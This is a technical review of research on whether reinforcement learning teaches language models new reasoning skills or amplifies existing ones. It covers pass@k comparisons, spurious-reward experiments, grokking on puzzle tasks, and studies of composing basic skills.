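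The problems solved only after RL are the best evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion in their own setting, but they are not decisive. If the base model has a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore reflect luck or the amplification of very rare solutions.

### RL often selects from what pretraining supplied

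Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so it is hard to tell which behaviours seen after RL came from it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems. Each set has a recognisable style. TinyGSM's solutions are short programs, OpenMathInstruct1's are programs in another format, and OpenMathInstruct2's are ordinary prose. The researchers then ran RL on GSM8K and tracked which style the models used.

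A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's style within one pass over the RL problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period, and its pass@64 slipped slightly by the end. The 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same data, instead settled on prose, which had been its least common style at the start.

RL did not always favor the more accurate answer style. When one pretraining mixture contained four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the small model initially used that dataset's style for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%, and RL moved it to TinyGSM's. With eight copies, RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's style, even though its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate, and it ended up with a lower score. Changing the pretraining mixture can therefore change what RL amplifies.

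RL did more than select a style, however. It also improved a model that had seen only TinyGSM and so had no other style to switch to. And after RL on GSM8K alone, the 1-billion-parameter models did better on the harder MATH-500 benchmark. The three whose pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2, which has problems modelled on MATH, gained about 10 points (from 33.4% to 43.8% in one case), while the other two gained 4 to 5. RL on easy problems evidently strengthened something that is also useful for harder ones, and it helped most where pretraining had already covered similar material.

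*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct reward with useless or misleading ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and 300 steps of GRPO changed its score as follows.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
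| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4-point gain must already have been in the model. The effect was largely confined to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards.

One possible explanation for the gain from random rewards is that the model writes Python code while reasoning, without running it, and does so more often after RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before RL and in over 90% afterwards. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. If both rates had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. That is about half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved as well.

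The effects of random rewards should in principle cancel out, since a good rollout is as likely to get a high score as a bad one. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from training on them to GRPO's clipping rule. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before it is clipped, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. The rule thus favours what the model already tends to do, which happens to be useful in Qwen's case.

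Others suspect that Qwen had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen and also found none on Llama, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains to RL triggering memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this because its own RL training data did not overlap with Qwen's listed sources, but that is a weak defence, since the suspicion is that Qwen memorised the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too, and it considers the question open.

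Results on newer problems fit the memorisation account better. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards clearly did better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorisation also complicates the pass@k debate, because a base model that has partly memorised a problem may solve it once in 1,024 attempts without being able to solve it by reasoning. But Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover with Llama, so memorisation by Qwen cannot fully explain it.

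Random rewards may be a useful test of what a model already contains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used them to train an OLMo-2 model on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the same was true of Qwen and Llama models. The instruction alone was evidently enough to bring out behaviour that RL could then strengthen.

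### Longer runs and tasks that start near zero

Yue and colleagues' GRPO run lasted 450 steps, and they left open whether much more RL could enable a model to solve problems its base model cannot. ProRL (prolonged RL) is the best-known attempt to show that it can. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite it as the main evidence that RL can add abilities. They report that Liu and colleagues (2025) used ProRL to expand what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Such puzzles are a better test for new abilities than school mathematics, which is abundant in pretraining data. But Sun and colleagues add that favourable results of this kind often come from large, mixed training sets, which makes it difficult to tell whether RL found a new strategy and, if so, how.

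Extra training can raise accuracy after it seems to have levelled off. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 more steps raised a model's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, ignoring formatting errors. The same paper shows that higher accuracy does not necessarily mean new abilities. It isolates 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, in both cases always picking the most likely token. When the base model instead made 64 randomly sampled attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

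Sun and colleagues looked for a task where the starting model had no successes for RL to amplify. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the family of puzzles they studied most, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The model writes the factory as a program, and a checker runs it on a set of tapes.

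The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, produced no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but complete solutions were still below 0.01%. They then continued training with the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress.

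The partial credit was essential, and it provided information that a pass/fail reward doesn't contain. It raised the success rate from undetectable to very low, which gave ordinary RL a few complete solutions to learn from. Training on simpler puzzles first could have the same effect, but only with the right type of puzzle. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target family, while equally hard puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not.

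The task was only partly new. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language and designed the puzzles, and the original game's solutions existed only as images on old websites. The underlying idea is more familiar, because a factory of this kind is close to a finite-state machine, a standard computer science topic that pretraining text covers at length. The model may therefore have learned how to express a known idea in an unfamiliar language with very few commands. Even so, RL did more than make an existing answer more likely. The 12,800 failures on the test set imply an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000 before RL, which raised it by a factor of at least 4,000.

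The method did not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and complete solutions stayed at zero. On a separate set of tasks, which required writing programs that simulate bouncing objects, the model sometimes succeeded before training, and 300 steps of ordinary RL raised its success rate to 70–85% on the basic level. The rate fell as the tasks got harder, to single digits on the hard level. It stayed near zero on scenes that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with motion that repeats perfectly. RL extended what the model had learned to moderately harder cases, but rarely to new kinds of problem.

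*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model found new solutions through RL with less help. The experiment used puzzles governed by a grammar of rules and limited each answer to 256 tokens. The ordinary solution to the hardest puzzles doesn't fit within that limit, so the model has to find a shorter one. The pretrained model had almost no success on these puzzles even in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it reliably solved them within 16 attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers improved results on the easier puzzles faster than RL at first, but RL later overtook it, by the widest margin on the hard puzzles. Because the setting is artificial, the researchers know exactly what the model had seen before, whereas Sun and colleagues could only make a case for what theirs had seen. The artificial setting is also further from real language.

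### Where the dispute stands

A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate fundamental and unresolved. Later work has shifted it from whether RL can discover anything to when it does. Qu argues that the answer depends on the state of the base model, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) quantifies this dependence. In its simulated world, an agent had to learn to change course after its own failures, against the habits of its base model. The outcome depended on the expected number of rollout groups containing a success that used the new action. RL reinforced the old habit when this number was below a threshold, but found the new action and applied it across different rules when the number was above it. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance, so a single run could mislead in either direction.

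This count is approximately the number of groups multiplied by pass@k, where k is the group size. Sun and colleagues used 48 groups of 16 per step, or 21,600 groups over 450 steps. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, about three of those groups would contain a success; at 1 in 1,000, about 340 would. This may be why partial credit made such a difference. The threshold itself will not apply to other settings, however, because the study covered one kind of conflict and one family of algorithms, and its fitted formula failed to predict results for model sizes outside the fit.

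For ordinary RL on mathematics and code, recent results mostly agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, reports that RL raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered success within 64 attempts by about three. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, that RL without outside help mostly reweights solutions the model already samples. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher provides that help by guiding the model on problems at or beyond its limit before RL consolidates what it learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but the teacher accounts for part of the gain. Exceptions include *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), where RL applied directly to pretraining checkpoints improved pass@32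 as well as pass@1, and Shen and colleagues' chess models, in which RL brought out some moves that had been almost absent.

There is less evidence on the effect of model size. *LUMOS* (2026) compares RL with SFT in models of up to 32 billion parameters and finds that RL's advantage shrinks at the largest size. It infers that RL adds ability to small models and mainly reduces the number of attempts large ones need. But SFT also generalised better as the models grew, which would narrow the gap whether RL was adding ability or reducing attempts. The largest models had 32 billion parameters in Yue and colleagues' study and 4 billion in Sun and colleagues', so neither result is much evidence about the far larger RL runs at leading developers.

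The evidence supports the view that RL usually makes existing abilities more reliable when the base model already succeeds some of the time and the reward is pass/fail. It also shows that RL can add abilities when something makes the first successes reachable, such as partial credit or easier related tasks. How often that happens in large-scale training is unknown.

### What each view would imply for spending

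Shen and colleagues write that extra compute should go to pretraining if RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that more should go to RL if it can add new ones.

If RL only made existing abilities more reliable, the base model's pass@k would set a ceiling on pass@1 after RL. A developer could measure that ceiling in advance, run RL until pass@1 levelled off, and spend the rest of the budget on pretraining, mid-training or distillation to raise it. RL would still be well worthwhile, because success within 256 attempts is of little use without a checker to pick out the right answer, and generating 256 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Pass@1 could also rise a long way before reaching the ceiling. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms on Omni-MATH, pass@1 after RL remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The developer could save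 money by stopping RL runs earlier, since Chen, Zheng and colleagues gained only 0.4 points of pass@1 from 15 further passes over the data at the end of a run.

If RL's gains came entirely from discovering new abilities, pretraining would only have to bring a model to the point where RL can get started, and further compute would do more good in RL. Developers would pay for hard tasks and for checkers that give partial credit, and they would have to let runs continue through long periods without visible progress. Sun and colleagues' model made about 346,000 attempts during the 450 steps before its breakthrough, when it seemed to be learning almost nothing. A developer who judged the run by its success rate would have stopped it. But progress on the harder puzzle family also looked flat, and no breakthrough followed, so developers would have to budget for long runs that fail.

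## Must the basic skills be in place before RL can combine them?

If RL can add abilities once a model has some chance of a first success, basic skills are an obvious candidate for what provides that chance. A model that can multiply, divide and convert dozens should solve Beth's cookie problem more often than one that cannot. This is hard to test on ordinary models, because outsiders rarely know which skills, or combinations of skills, the models learned from their pretraining text.

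Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control what the model has learned. They invent operations or facts that don't appear on the web, teach some of them by next-token training, and hold back the combinations. They then run RL and test the model on combinations it has never seen. If RL works, they can remove one part of the training at a time to find out which parts were necessary. The tasks are simple and the models are small, usually 100 million to 8 billion parameters.

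### RL can teach a model to combine skills it has

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes adjacent repeated letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another sorts letters alphabetically. A problem that applies both in that order has the answer "aehist".

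In the first of two training stages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw a function's code and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 examples of correct workings, with the code deleted from the prompts so that the model had to remember what each function does. The second stage was RL with a pass/fail reward, and its prompts gave only the functions' names. The test problems combined functions from a different group than the RL problems did, so the model could not succeed by remembering particular pairs.

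| Functions in the test problem | After RL on single functions | After RL on pairs | After fine-tuning on its own correct answers to pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | below 25% | 64% | 15% |
| 3 | near zero | 27% | at most 2.6% |
| 4 | near zero | about 15% | – |

Learning single functions did not make the model good at combining them. The model that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If combining them took no extra skill, it would have solved about 81% (0.9²) of the two-function problems, but it solved fewer than 25%. What the model learned from RL on pairs partly carried over to longer chains. It solved 64% of pairs, which corresponds to 80% per function and would predict 51% on chains of three, but it solved only 27% of those. Some functions lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder and may explain part of the shortfall.

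The errors changed too. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by applying only one function, and over a third misread the order of nesting. Afterwards, no answers ignored the combination, and the most common outcome, at 55%, was an error within a single function.

This gain also holds when measured by pass@k. On five-function problems, a model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on school mathematics. On Yuan and colleagues' one- and two-function problems, the lead also shrank as k grew, because the starting model could already solve many of them given enough attempts. RL on pairs therefore had some correct answers to reinforce from the beginning, so these results do not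 show that RL can discover composition without any initial successes.

The ability to combine also transferred to a different task. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target using given numbers, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). The researchers taught a model the basics of both tasks and then ran RL only on string problems. RL on combined string functions raised its success on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%, whereas RL on single functions raised it only to about 20%. On four-number problems, the model trained on combined functions reached about 6%, while the other models were near zero.

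### What happens when a skill is missing

The Countdown experiment included a control model that had learned to combine string functions but had not been trained in the basics of Countdown. It failed completely, so the ability to combine skills did not help a model that lacked the basic ones.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested the same point with facts instead of operations. They invented biographies of thousands of people, linked by 39 relations such as spouse, boss and mentor. The two basic skills were recalling facts from training and reading new facts in the prompt, and the combined questions needed both. For example, the model might have to read the name of a company's chief editor in the prompt, then remember who that editor's business partner is in order to give the partner's occupation.

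The experiment tested Qwen-2.5-1.5B on three kinds of combined question. Some followed a path of relations that had appeared in training, but with different people. Others put familiar relations in a new order. The hardest included a relation that no training question had used.

| Training | Familiar paths | New paths | Unseen relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on the two separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
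| SFT, then RL, on the separate skills | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| SFT on the separate skills, then RL on combined questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| SFT on combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| SFT on the separate skills and combined questions together | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

SFT on combined questions gave the best score on familiar paths and the worst on unseen relations, which suggests the model had mostly memorised paths. An appendix gives 7.8% on unseen relations for what appears to be the same test, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Starting from the two separate skills, RL roughly doubled every score using 12,800 combined questions, whereas SFT had used about 181,000.

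It is fairer to compare the two starting models after both have had RL. Over three runs, the model that began with separate skills scored 48.8% on unseen relations, and the one that began with combined questions scored 31.5%. On the other two kinds of question, they were within three points. With Llama-3.2-1B, the model that began with combined questions scored 9 points higher on familiar paths and 13 points higher on new paths, but the one that began with separate skills scored 20 points higher on unseen relations. Teaching the skills separately therefore helps mainly with unseen relations.

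Cheng and colleagues then took away one skill at a time, training one starting model only to recall and another only to read. They gave both the same RL as before, but neither generalised well. Partly learning a skill was not enough either. Starting RL from an early SFT checkpoint, which still had a high training loss, led to much lower final scores than starting from later ones.

The last comparison in their table weakens the case that only RL can combine skills. SFT on all three kinds of question reached 43.3% on unseen relations, only about 8 points below the version with RL. Much of SFT's earlier shortfall apparently came from leaving the separate skills out of its training data.

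In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) could measure how much practice a basic skill needs because they controlled pretraining as well. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. Each problem has a known number of arithmetic operations and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counts as correct only if every step is right.

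In one experiment, the pretraining data contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and a small share of school problems with only two operations. RL then trained the model equally on both kinds of problem, at every level of difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not teach the model to solve them. At 1%, or about 100 million tokens, the model learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, evidently by applying the longer chains of reasoning it had learned from zoo problems.

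The exposure a model needs in pretraining depends on how rich the examples are and on what the RL data contains, so the 1% figure is not a general threshold. In another of their experiments, school problems were again only 0.1% of pretraining but had up to 20 operations, and the model did well on them after RL even if the RL data contained no school problems. But when two-operation school problems made up 1% of pretraining, RL barely helped unless school problems also made up around 10% of the RL data.

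### Having the skills is not enough

RL on the separate skills did little to improve performance on combined problems in either the string experiment or the biography experiment. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics after training models by RL on each skill in a pair separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both.

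He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for the same number of RL steps. One copy practised single operations on data structures, such as inserting a 4 at position 2 of a list, and another practised sequences of operations. Practice on sequences improved both single operations and sequences. Practice on single operations helped slightly with sequences that repeated one operation, but hardly at all with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. On a task where intermediate results branch and later merge, the model did single operations almost perfectly, but its success on the whole task quickly fell to near zero as the problems grew longer.

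He and colleagues give two reasons: errors accumulate over a sequence, and practice on single operations does not cover the intermediate states that come up partway through a long sequence. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) takes the idea further by treating the passing of inputs between functions as something to learn in its own right, and adds ten such "routing" patterns to 24 of the string functions.

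RL on combined problems does not always work either, because the model must already be able to solve some of them. For example, Qu's small models could rotate a five-digit string and add three to its first digit, but could not chain the two. Qu also prepared versions that had practised rotation but never addition, and gave some of each kind 100 or 300 worked examples of chains. The table shows each version's success rate per attempt before and after the same RL procedure.

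| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, 100 chains | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, 300 chains | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both skills | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0 |
| Both skills, 100 chains | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both skills, 300 chains | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

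A hundred examples were enough to get RL started in models that had both skills, but had no effect on models that had practised only rotation. With 300 examples, even the rotation-only models began to succeed, in 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts, and RL raised that to between 17% and 40%. Yet before RL, these models still failed at least 99% of the time when asked only to add three to the first digit. They had learned addition only as part of a chain, so testing it in isolation would have suggested that they lacked the skill.

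Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a similar result in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by invented symbols. They then ran RL on problems that chained three to five parts, each using the answer to the one before. RL improved the model substantially if the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, but not at all if the data included only the separate parts.

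They note that this is in tension with the string experiment, where no such examples were needed. The results may differ because the Llama model could already solve some pairs of functions when RL began training it on pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL on problems with three parts and used a much smaller model. Llama had also presumably been trained on a lot of ordinary code that applies one function to the output of another, so the form of the problem was not new, even though the functions were.

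A third experiment fits this explanation. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) ran RL directly on chains of four string functions, and accuracy stayed below 3%. Warming up with SFT on compositions raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens as the direct attempt.

These results also qualify Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that RL is a key ingredient in learning to combine skills. In their comparison, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers worked badly. But the warm-up accounted for most of the final accuracy on chains of four, and 300 worked chains took Gemma to 96% before any RL. Next-token training can evidently teach composition if the examples are good enough. The advantage of RL is clearer when the test differs from the training data. For example, He and colleagues found that SFT on worked solutions did well on problems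 of the trained length but much worse on longer ones, while accuracy fell less with RL.

### Problems at the edge of the model's ability

The choice of RL problems can determine whether a model gets any successes to learn from. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts, it could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran RL on about 200,000 problems from one difficulty range at a time.

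RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best. It raised pass@128 on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than anything the model had trained on. When RL used problems from the pretraining range, or problems with 17 to 20 operations, the reward stagnated, as expected from the GRPO update rule when problems are too easy or too hard.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern, but here it appeared in models that also gained new abilities on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the two sides of the debate had measured different levels of difficulty. They advise selecting problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and selecting again as the model improves.

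Mid-training can make harder problems usable for RL. One comparison of the two at equal compute converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. The RL recipe included a reference model, so each rollout token counted as 5/3 of a mid-training token. With six rollouts per problem and 2,048 tokens per rollout, RL on 102,400 problems was equivalent to about 2.1 billion mid-training tokens. Both stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations.

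At equal compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Using 20% of the compute for RL gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% gave the highest pass@1 on harder problems. Mid-training saved compute, but RL alone could catch up on at least one measure, achieving the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more.

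The comparison equalises compute but not information. Mid-training gave the model complete worked solutions, whereas RL gave it only a score for each attempt. The result does not establish what a developer should do when no worked solutions to the target problems are available.

A separate experiment varied the share of pretraining data made up of harder problems, those near the ten-operation limit. RL contributed most when this share was 20%, adding more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, RL contributed less but the final model was better. A large gain from RL can therefore simply mean that the model still had a lot to learn after pretraining.

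### Amplification, composition-limited and acquisition-limited

Qu proposes measuring, before RL begins, both how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each basic skill when the prompt names the operation and supplies the input. Pass@k estimates the first, using as many attempts as the compute budget allows. The second is the score of the weakest skill, since one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution. Together the two measurements give three regimes.

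| Regime | Basic skills | Complete solutions | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplification | Reliable | The model finds some | Ordinary RL |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | The model finds almost none | Worked combinations, easier combinations, hints or partial credit |
| Acquisition-limited | At least one is missing | The model finds almost none | Mid-training or SFT on the missing skill |

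A model might be given the string 47201 and the instructions "rotate, add three, rotate". Moving the first digit to the end gives 72014. Adding three to the first digit gives 02014, because 7 + 3 wraps round to 0, and rotating again gives 20140. Before RL, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model with both skills scores essentially 100% on each operation but solves none of the test chains. The problem is therefore composition-limited for this model. More practice at rotating or adding would be wasted, and RL on full chains has no correct answers to reinforce.

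The same problem falls into a different regime for other versions of the model. The version trained only on rotation cannot add three, so its problem is acquisition-limited. The version with both skills and 300 worked chains is in the amplification regime, because it solves 53% of the test chains at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). RL then raises its success per attempt from 19% to 87% and its pass@64 to 97%. RL also lets the model solve some chains that it had failed in all 64 earlier attempts, so the boundary between amplifying and composing is not sharp.

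Qu offers no principled way to set the cut-offs between regimes, but says they should depend on how many attempts RL will make. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts may be composition-limited for a short run but not for a long one. The diagnosis can also be wrong. Gemma looked exactly as composition-limited as the two Qwen models on the test problems, yet its rare successes on the training problems were enough for RL to learn from.

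Giving a model part of a correct solution can help show why it fails. Qu suggests supplying the first step, then the first two, and so on, and recording how often the model finishes. If the model performs each operation reliably and finishes most solutions with a little help, it probably has trouble choosing and ordering the steps.

### Are basic skills necessary or sufficient?

In these experiments, having the basic skills was not enough for RL to combine them. Two of the three models with both string skills learned nothing from RL on chains, and nor did the model that could do every part of the symbolic arithmetic learn anything from RL. Even when RL could combine skills, it usually required training on combined problems.

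Whether the basic skills were necessary depends on what counts as having a skill. RL failed or achieved little when the model had no way to perform one of the steps. But the model did not have to learn each skill separately or be able to perform it on request. The rotation-only models picked up addition from worked chains, almost always failed when tested on addition alone, and still improved under RL. Yuan and colleagues do not claim that basic skills are strictly necessary, and they leave open whether a model could learn the skills and their combinations at the same time through larger-scale RL.

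Nearly all the results fit the requirement that the model must sometimes produce a complete solution to a training problem, as coverage theory predicts. On this view, basic skills matter because they make complete solutions more likely. Qu concedes that the experiments do not establish that measuring basic skills improves predictions about RL beyond what measuring complete solutions allows.

There is some evidence that separate skills help RL beyond raising the success rate it starts from. Cheng and colleagues prepared models by SFT on 10% or 20% of the combined questions, so that their scores before RL were similar to those of the model with two separate skills. RL barely improved these models but nearly doubled the scores of the model with separate skills. However, the comparison matched the models on average accuracy, not pass@k. A model that has memorised some paths may solve those questions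 every time and the rest never, which leaves little new for RL to reinforce, while a model with both skills may solve many more questions some of the time. Matching the models on pass@k over the RL questions would show whether separate skills have a benefit of their own.

### How far can small artificial tasks be trusted?

The general findings are more trustworthy than the specific thresholds. Several groups, using different tasks and models, found that skills do not combine automatically and that RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The thresholds of 1% of pretraining and 100 worked chains each come from a single setting, and both changed when the researchers altered the data or the model.

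The main findings have held up in somewhat larger models. Cheng and colleagues found the same advantage on unseen relations at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested models with up to 30 billion. It joined existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next, trained models by RL on chains of two problems, and tested them on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, against 40% after RL on the original problems, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, against 58%. On tool-calling benchmarks, He and colleagues report preliminary evidence that practice on separate skills transfers poorly to tasks that combine them.

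However, those larger models already solved at least 40% of the three-problem chains without any RL on chains, whereas the small models had success rates of zero. A general-purpose model has been trained on many worked examples that combine common skills, so for everyday mathematics and code it will often start in the amplification regime. The artificial experiments are probably more informative about unfamiliar or very long tasks, where a capable model may still find no complete solutions.

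*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that the difficulty of combining skills depends on the structure of the combination as well as the number of steps, which artificial tasks also tend to obscure. In Countdown, models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones. Among expressions of the same depth, they had lasting trouble with those that had most of their operations on the right.

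The kind of combination may matter even more. In bouncing-object simulation tasks, Sun and colleagues found that RL-trained models could combine skills in ways they had almost never managed before. They contrast this with the weak results in *OMEGA*, and suggest that code often lets a model merge separate modules, whereas a hard mathematics problem may require a new step to connect two methods. Chaining string functions is much closer to merging modules, so success at it is weak evidence that RL can find the connecting idea in a difficult proof.

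Natural tasks also do not come with a list of their basic skills. The researchers knew their chains needed rotation and addition because they had invented the task. A software project can be divided into skills in many ways, and a developer who tests the wrong ones may conclude the model is ready when it is not. Counting complete solutions avoids this problem because it needs only a checker. But a count of zero does not show whether the model lacks a skill or only the ability to combine the skills it has.

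## Which skills are worth teaching before RL, and with what data?

Researchers have studied preparation in general-purpose models by taking models that respond badly to RL, changing what they learn beforehand, and checking whether RL then works. Their experiments cover three kinds of preparation that people often group together as "basic skills". Knowledge is information the model cannot work out from the question, such as the fact that a dozen is 12. A procedure is an operation the model can carry out reliably, such as multiplying 8 by 12 or sending a correctly formatted request to a calculator. A habit of reasoning is something the model tends to do when approaching problems, such as checking whether its answer fits the question.

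### Habits of reasoning

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, ran the same RL on two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the Countdown number puzzle. Both models started at a similarly low level, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30, while Llama's improved much less. The numbers in each puzzle were random, so Qwen cannot simply have memorised the answers, as some researchers suspect it did on school mathematics.

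Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits that might explain the difference. The examples below use the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Habit | What the model does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Checks a result against the goal | (30 − 25) × 4 is 20, not 32 |
| Backtracking | Drops a failing approach and tries another | 20 is too low, so go back and use the 3 as well |
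| Subgoal setting | Splits the problem into smaller steps | First turn 25 and 30 into a small number |
| Backward chaining | Works from the goal towards the given numbers | 32 is 8 × 4, so make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 |

Before RL, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which still rarely backtracked.

Before RL, they fine-tuned both models on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test whether the habits caused the difference. They made several versions of this set with different combinations of habits. Every version that included backtracking led to large gains under RL, and Llama matched or overtook the original Qwen. When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and made the other two rarer.

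Longer answers alone did not help. Llama stayed at around 30–35% with two control sets, one with empty reasoning and one with a string of placeholder tokens as long as the real reasoning. In another set, every solution showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer. Llama improved as much after training on these as on correct solutions.

The wrong answers may have done no harm because an example only has to show the model how to continue after a failed guess, and an unsuccessful solution can do that as well as a successful one. As a rough calculation, suppose each guess at a puzzle has a 5% chance of being right. A model that makes one guess per rollout succeeds 5% of the time, while a model that makes up to ten independent guesses, checking each one and stopping when it finds a solution, succeeds about 40% of the time. RL then selects the rollouts that end in a correct answer.

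This result does not show that correct examples are unimportant in general. The wrong solutions were still about Countdown, and presumably much of their arithmetic was right, so they gave Llama practice in the procedures as well as the habits. Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check, whereas a model needs to know enough mathematics to recognise an error in a proof.

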